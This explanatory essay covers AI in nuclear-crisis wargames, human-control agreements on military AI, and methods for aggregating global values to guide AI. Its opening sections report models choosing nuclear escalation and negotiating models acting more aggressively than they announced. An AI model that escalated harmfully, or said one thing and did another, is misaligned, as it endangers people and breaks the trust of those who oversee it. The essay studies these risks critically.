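These figures are weaker evidence that AI models favor nuclear war than they seem. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalated further on a given turn generally gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game, so a model that made concessions was playing badly. Payne also compared the models with each other, not with people playing by the same rules. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did include national-security experts, and Payne reports that the models in it were significantly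 more aggressive than the humans.

More troubling, one model's behavior changed greatly with the circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate was 0% without a deadline and 75% with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change, and the sample was small. But an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

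The models were also unreliable negotiators. In low-level confrontations, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once a confrontation became more serious, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. A government that relied on such a negotiator might gain an advantage in one crisis but enter the next with a damaged reputation.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, proliferation and arms control, and eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose to use a nuclear weapon most often, but in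 only 1.9% of its answers.

That is far below Payne's 95% of games, partly because a game contains many decisions and rewards escalation. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, it would have about a 32% chance of doing so at least once in twenty decisions.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts, even though the runs differed only in the order of the options. Two generals who asked the same question might therefore get different advice.

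The language a model works in can affect its advice as much as chance does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

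Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching always won, so the launch rates do not predict real advice. He also did not test Chinese, which an AI arbitrator between the United States and China would presumably use alongside English. Each government would want proof that the language of the evidence did not affect the verdict.

Newer models may do better on any of these tests. Payne expected the three models he tested to be superseded quickly, and nobody in these studies proposed giving a language model control of nuclear weapons. The results matter mainly for models used as advisers, because a human may see one confident recommendation and not the four others the model might have given. Users can reduce this problem by asking repeatedly, varying the wording and comparing models, if the crisis leaves them time.

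### Reserving military decisions for humans

The opposite proposal is to declare some decisions off limits to machines. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues.

Donald Trump and Xi appeared to extend it when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the two governments described the result differently. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the American account in a television interview the next day, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Trump spoke more vaguely of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

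China's account was broader and did not single out the armed forces. Xinhua, as cited by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control". The foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Xi had used nearly the same phrase about AI in general at the White House in September. The phrase therefore does not prove that China made a new military commitment in Shenzhen.

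No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's version leaves its scope unclear, because the first half covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions. A drone that chose its own targets in a small raid would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried writes more generally that deciding when a human is meaningfully "in the loop" requires legal and political judgement as well as technical knowledge.

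The understanding requires little of the United States if one approval is enough. American military policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and it allows autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills to protect human responsibility in military AI had not passed.

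A stricter reading would slow both armed forces. Suppose ten officers work eight hours a day reviewing targets that an AI has proposed. With 300 targets a day, an officer can spend 16 minutes on each, but with 3,000 this falls to 96 seconds, not much more than the Patriot crew had. An army that kept the 16 minutes would strike more slowly than one that did not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions are left to them.

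Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Monitoring from outside would be hard because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered its launch. An inspector could check that a command system requires a human signature, but its owner could switch off that requirement after the inspector left.

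## How could the values that AI should serve be identified for the whole world?

A rule that humans must control AI leaves open which humans should control it and what they should tell it to do. One model may answer questions about abortion, blasphemy or a disputed border for users in a hundred countries, and somebody has to decide how it should answer. An AI that inspected data centres for rival governments would also need instructions that all of them could accept. *Value aggregation* is any procedure that turns many people's differing values into one set of instructions for an AI or an institution. Voting is the most familiar kind, but someone must first decide who gets a vote.

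### One state, one vote or one person, one vote

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so 97 make a majority. According to the 2026 UN figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*, the 97 least populous members, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, have about 285 million people in total. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives the world's population as 8.30 billion, so a majority of states could represent only 3.4% of humanity. Important resolutions need two-thirds of the votes, or 129 states if every member votes, but the 129 least populous members have less than 9% of the world's people.

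When each state has one vote, Tuvalu's vote counts for about 158,000 times as much per inhabitant as India's. Equal votes help protect small states from large ones, but they are a poor way to find out what humanity values.

Weighting votes by population has the opposite fault if governments cast them. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have 51% of the world's people, so seven governments could outvote the other 186. Each government would also cast its whole population's votes as a block, including those of people who oppose the government. Letting individuals vote directly would avoid block voting, but there has never been a world election.

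In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose suggested a compromise in which a state's votes rise with the square root of its population. India would then have about 400 times as many votes as Tuvalu. Penrose reasoned that one voter's chance of tipping a national decision falls with the square root of the number of voters, so his formula would give people everywhere about the same influence. This assumes that people vote independently, which they rarely do. None of these systems counts people who are not yet born, although they might live with the results for longest.

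### How majority voting can go in a circle

Even when everyone agrees on who should vote, a majority may have no consistent view. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose whether an AI should follow the law of the user's country, one world standard, or each user's own choice on moral questions.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Local law | World standard | User's choice |
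| Group 2 | World standard | User's choice | Local law |
| Group 3 | User's choice | Local law | World standard |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer local law to a world standard. Groups 1 and 2 prefer a world standard to the user's choice. But groups 2 and 3 prefer the user's choice to local law, so each option loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

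Suppose majorities prefer local law to the world standard, the world standard to the user's choice, and the user's choice to local law. A chairperson who holds two votes could then decide the result by setting their order, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If local law faces the world standard first, local law wins and then loses to the user's choice. If the world standard faces the user's choice first, the world standard wins and then loses to local law.

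### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- The method gives a consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
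- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Methods that award points usually fail the third. Suppose five people each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins with seven points to A's six. If the organisers remove C, A beats B by three people to two. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the result without changing anyone's preferences, which is a serious concern when an AI company writes the list.

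The theorem does not show that collective decisions are impossible or arbitrary, or that circles are common. Circles cannot arise if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This might be true of a limit on the size of training runs. If so, the median person's favourite limit would beat any other in a majority vote. A method can also avoid the theorem's result by asking how strongly people feel, though people could exaggerate, and it is hard to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Arrow also took people's rankings as fixed, so his theorem does not cover what happens when people talk to each other and change them.

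### Extrapolated volition

Some proposals would have AI serve what people would want if they were better informed, rather than what they want now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those predicted wishes agreed. An action would be easier to block through disagreement than to bring about through agreement, so the AI would mostly leave alone the matters on which people still differed. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure, which the predicted wishes could replace.

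This approach avoids locking in today's moral errors. An AI that had followed the majority opinion of 1800 would have defended slavery in much of the world. But nobody knows how to do the calculation, and people's predicted wishes might have little in common. The predictions could also depend on the path of the extrapolation. For example, a person who read the Quran before Darwin might end up with different values from one who read Darwin first.

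The political danger is that people could not check the answer. If an AI announced that Indonesians would support a policy after enough thought, an Indonesian who opposed it could not prove otherwise. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers can justify coercion by claiming to serve people's "real" selves, whose supposed wishes match the rulers' own. An institution today could not safely act on such a claim, but it could take the milder step of giving people information and time before asking for their views, as some of the trials of public input tried to do.

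### A parliament of moral views

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord of Oxford University asked how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. They imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. For a whole population, each view could instead have delegates in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

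Newberry and Ord favoured *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. This gives minorities something to bargain with, though a lottery seems a strange way to make moral decisions. Suppose a majority with 60 seats and a minority with 40 disagree about two rules for AI. The numbers show what each side gains if it gets its way.

| Rule | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
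|---|---|---|
| How AI portrays sacred figures | 1 | 10 |
| How freely AI discusses politics | 10 | 1 |

Under ordinary majority voting, the majority wins both votes and gains 11 while the minority gains nothing, so the majority has no reason to compromise. Under proportional chances voting, the majority can expect only 6.6 (60% of 11) and the minority 4.4. If the majority gives way on sacred figures and the minority on politics, each side gains 10, so both will agree to the trade.

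The parliament doesn't require anyone to compare the two sides' gains on a common scale, because each side judges the trade by its own values. But a group with 1% of the seats that wanted to end civilisation would have a 1% chance of winning the lottery, unless the others offered it concessions to drop that goal. A parliament for humanity would therefore have to rule out some options beforehand, and its members could not use the same lottery to decide which. The delegates are also imaginary, so somebody would have to program them or appoint real people, and then decide how many seats each view deserved, which brings back the problem of who counts.

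### Principles that people with different values can accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Developers don't need to find the true moral theory to do this. For example, a Catholic and an atheist may both oppose torture for different reasons, and an AI can refuse to assist with torture without deciding whose reasons are right.

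Gabriel discussed three ways to find such principles. Developers could start from values that already have wide support, such as human rights. They could ask what rules people would choose from behind John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own nationality, wealth or religion. Or they could combine people's actual views by voting or deliberation.

Human rights are the best developed candidate for a worldwide set of values. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. But the UN then had only 58 members, and most of Africa was under colonial rule, so the vote is weak evidence of worldwide agreement at the time. Many more states have since joined human rights treaties, though some of them routinely break them.

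The larger difficulty is that people can accept the same principle and disagree about what it requires. Free expression and protection from discrimination are both human rights, yet French and American judges may disagree about whether a given insult is lawful. OpenAI had the same difficulty with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) cites a line telling models generally to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and says readers could interpret it in many ways.

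Gabriel's approach works best when it leaves most questions open. A model in Jakarta and a model in Stockholm can treat alcohol differently without harming anyone in the other city, but they need a common rule on helping someone make a pathogen, because it could spread from one city to the other.

### The long reflection

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill would put off the hardest questions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that would end its prospects. It would then enter a *long reflection*, in which people study and debate what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill similarly argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for a world that keeps its options open and lets different moral views compete.

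Irreversible choices might include giving an AI permanent control over law, or letting the first country to reach other star systems claim them. People could keep making ordinary decisions while they reflect. Ord thought that even centuries of reflection would be short compared with the future at stake.

It is hard to see who would enforce the delay. If one state decided to go ahead, the others would have to stop it or accept the result. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to prevent competition, and that people would come to value stability over change. The long reflection was meant to keep humanity from fixing its values too early, but an authority strong enough to enforce it might itself fix them too early. Long debate also doesn't guarantee agreement or truth. Philosophers have argued about justice for over two thousand years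 without settling what it is.

A shorter version is more practical. States could refuse to make any AI system's goals permanent, and could require a second decision, years after the first, before taking an irreversible step. Both rules would delay a few choices without trying to halt change worldwide.

### The first trials of public input

AI developers have started asking people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. In Anthropic's usage, a *constitution* is a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training. About 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals.

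The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a public constitution and trained a small model on it. For comparison, they trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. These results are good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. Every participant lived in the United States, however, so the results are not evidence of what the whole world values.

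*The PRISM alignment dataset* (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants rated the answers during the conversations, and researchers can connect each rating to the person's background and stated values. The ranking of the models changed with the region the raters came from, so a developer that asks only Americans which answer is better may choose a different model from the one that Africans or Asians would prefer. However, PRISM's samples reflected the census in only two countries, and 1,500 people are too few to represent all 75.

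Asking more people may not be enough to identify their values if the models all offer them similar answers. A participant who sees four polite, secular, cautious replies cannot use her choice to show that she wanted a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) argues that this sameness hides some of the main ways values differ around the world. The researchers prompted models to produce contrasting answers, then collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

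### An AI mediator

Ratings record what people prefer when they answer alone. The *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, tries to help people reach a common position. It takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion could produce agreement. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
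2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

The voting rule can pick a winner even when majorities prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. The tradeoff is that it violates Arrow's third condition, so which draft wins can depend on what other drafts are on the list.

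More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, showed a similar effect.

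The 56% figure is less impressive than it seems because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The British participants also shared a political system and a language. Mediating between Indians and Pakistanis on the status of Kashmir would be far harder, and each side would want to know who had trained the system. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

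### OpenAI's survey and its follow-up

In 2025, OpenAI ran its own trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of whom were in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. All the participants could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

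The participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Countries' laws and customs differ most on these last three subjects, so the average may hide the disagreements that matter most for a world standard.

OpenAI acknowledged other weaknesses. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI chose the requests, and participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. For example, a person could approve of erotic writing without considering the safety of children. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether its proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

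In *CoVal*, a follow-up from January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) investigated why people preferred one answer to another, using criteria that the earlier participants had written or rated for each request. They kept about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores agreed with the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time.

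The criteria therefore predict a group's judgments better than an individual's. That makes them useful for setting a default, but they can also hide minority views. For example, for a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants' criteria included leaving out moral and religious commentary, explaining the Islamic context, and discussing the effects on gender equality. The short version kept gender equality and dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. Different participants might well have kept the Islamic context and dropped gender equality.

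### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach more countries. According to the project's *How the World Lives with AI*, more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in seven rounds during 2025. An online system asked them questions and explored their reasons. Of the participants, 58% said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives.

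The Collective Intelligence Project's two accounts of the year conflict. *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues and more than 10,000 participants. It also reports that 58%, not 37%, thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. The word "local" or a different round might explain part of the gap, and one of the figures might be a mistake. A figure that differs by 21 points between two reports from the same organisation is too unreliable to base policy on.

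Each round has about 1,000 participants. A random sample of that size can estimate a worldwide percentage to within about three points. If the sample is spread evenly over 70 countries, it includes about 14 people from each, and an estimate for one country could be off by 26 points. To measure views in each UN member state as precisely as the worldwide figure, the organisers would need about 1,000 people from each, or 193,000 in total. They would also have to reach people with no internet access.

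The dialogues have since moved on to practical choices. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they wanted from AI, as governments considered how to share the wealth it creates. Institutions can use answers to questions like this more easily because participants can compare actual policies.

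### What changed in the models

Few of these trials led to a change that an outsider can trace.

| Trial | What followed |
|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | An experimental model, and later one new principle in the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's main model |
| PRISM (2024) | A public dataset for other researchers |
| Habermas Machine (2024) | Group statements for the participants, and no new rules for a chatbot |
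| OpenAI's survey (2025) | Changes to the text of the Model Spec |
| CoVal (2026) | A public dataset and a way of scoring models |
| Global Dialogues (2025) | Reported influence on companies and governments |

In March 2024, Anthropic announced with Claude 3 that it had added a principle to Claude's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights. This is the clearest case of public input reaching a widely used model, but it is one principle on a subject few people would dispute.

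OpenAI's changes were also small. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an article from a company that resells access to AI models, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular groups, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, which it postponed. It may have been right both times, since the participants hadn't considered what would happen if millions of people used such a feature. But these were the cases in which the public and the company disagreed, and the company prevailed. OpenAI had also said that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

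The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings, and that tests based on public input influenced how companies tuned and released models. It does not name any of these models or describe what changed in them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among its partners, so it has a reason to describe their cooperation generously. A published comparison of one model's answers before and after such a change would be much more convincing.

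### Do states already represent their peoples?

Defenders of the present order can object that the world already has a system for finding out what peoples want, in which citizens choose governments and governments negotiate. On this view, a thousand people whom a company picked, paid and questioned have no right to speak for anyone else, because nobody voted for them and nobody can remove them. The company also chooses the questions and decides which answers to accept.

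A distinction that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew in 1967 makes this objection more precise. A representative can *resemble* other people, as a good sample does, or *act for* them with their permission and answer to them afterwards. The trials offer at best the first kind of representation. OpenAI itself doubted that a process with so many automated parts would be legitimate enough.

Many governments don't offer the second kind either. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Without India, whose government rejects its rating, the figure would still be about 54%. A diplomat from a one-party state has legal authority to vote in the General Assembly, but the vote is weak evidence of what that state's people think. Taiwan's 23 million people have an elected government but no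 seat, while the 44 least populous members, with about 21 million people in total, have one each. Myanmar's government denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya minority.

A survey may be the only way for people in these positions to tell anyone who writes rules for AI what they think. It may not work well, since people who fear the police have good reason to give safe answers. Still, if an anonymous sample of Iranians wanted a model to explain how to avoid online censorship, that would be better evidence of their values than their government's speech on the subject.

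International agencies and civil-society groups can also gather a global sample. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* was conducted in 36 languages across 21 countries, which the agency says represent 63% of the world's population. In 2021 a group of civil-society organisations held a Global Assembly of 100 people before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They drew locations by lottery according to population density, and local groups then recruited people there. On average, such a lottery gives India and China together about 35 of the 100 seats, and the 97 least populous UN members about three in total.

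### Whether public input could replace governments

The evidence supports using these methods to advise institutions. A survey or an assembly can show that a rule would offend people its drafters never consulted, and experiments with the Habermas Machine suggest that discussion can uncover agreement that votes miss. But the results depend on who takes part, which options the organisers offer and how they word the questions. These weaknesses would be serious if the results were binding rather than advisory.

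Replacing governments would also require powers that no sample of the public has. Participants in the Global Dialogues cannot inspect a data centre, punish a state that cheats, or offer China a concession in return for stricter inspections. Nobody could hold them responsible for a disastrous decision once the dialogue ended. Even if 58% of people believed that AI makes better decisions than politicians, that would not give a company permission to decide for them.

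Ireland combined the two kinds of representation well. From 2016 to 2018, a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chosen to reflect the population, heard evidence on abortion and recommended allowing it. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly did not change the law itself, but it helped politicians take up a subject they had long avoided.

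A citizens' assembly's proposal may also fail in a referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004. About 58% of voters supported it the next year, just short of the 60% that the government had required.

No world referendum can approve an assembly's advice on AI, so states and companies would need another way to respond to it. The UN could commission an assembly and let its members choose some of the questions, and developers and governments could promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. A developer that accepted a recommendation could test its model before and after the change and publish both results. If it refused, it would have to give reasons that its users, regulators and government could challenge.
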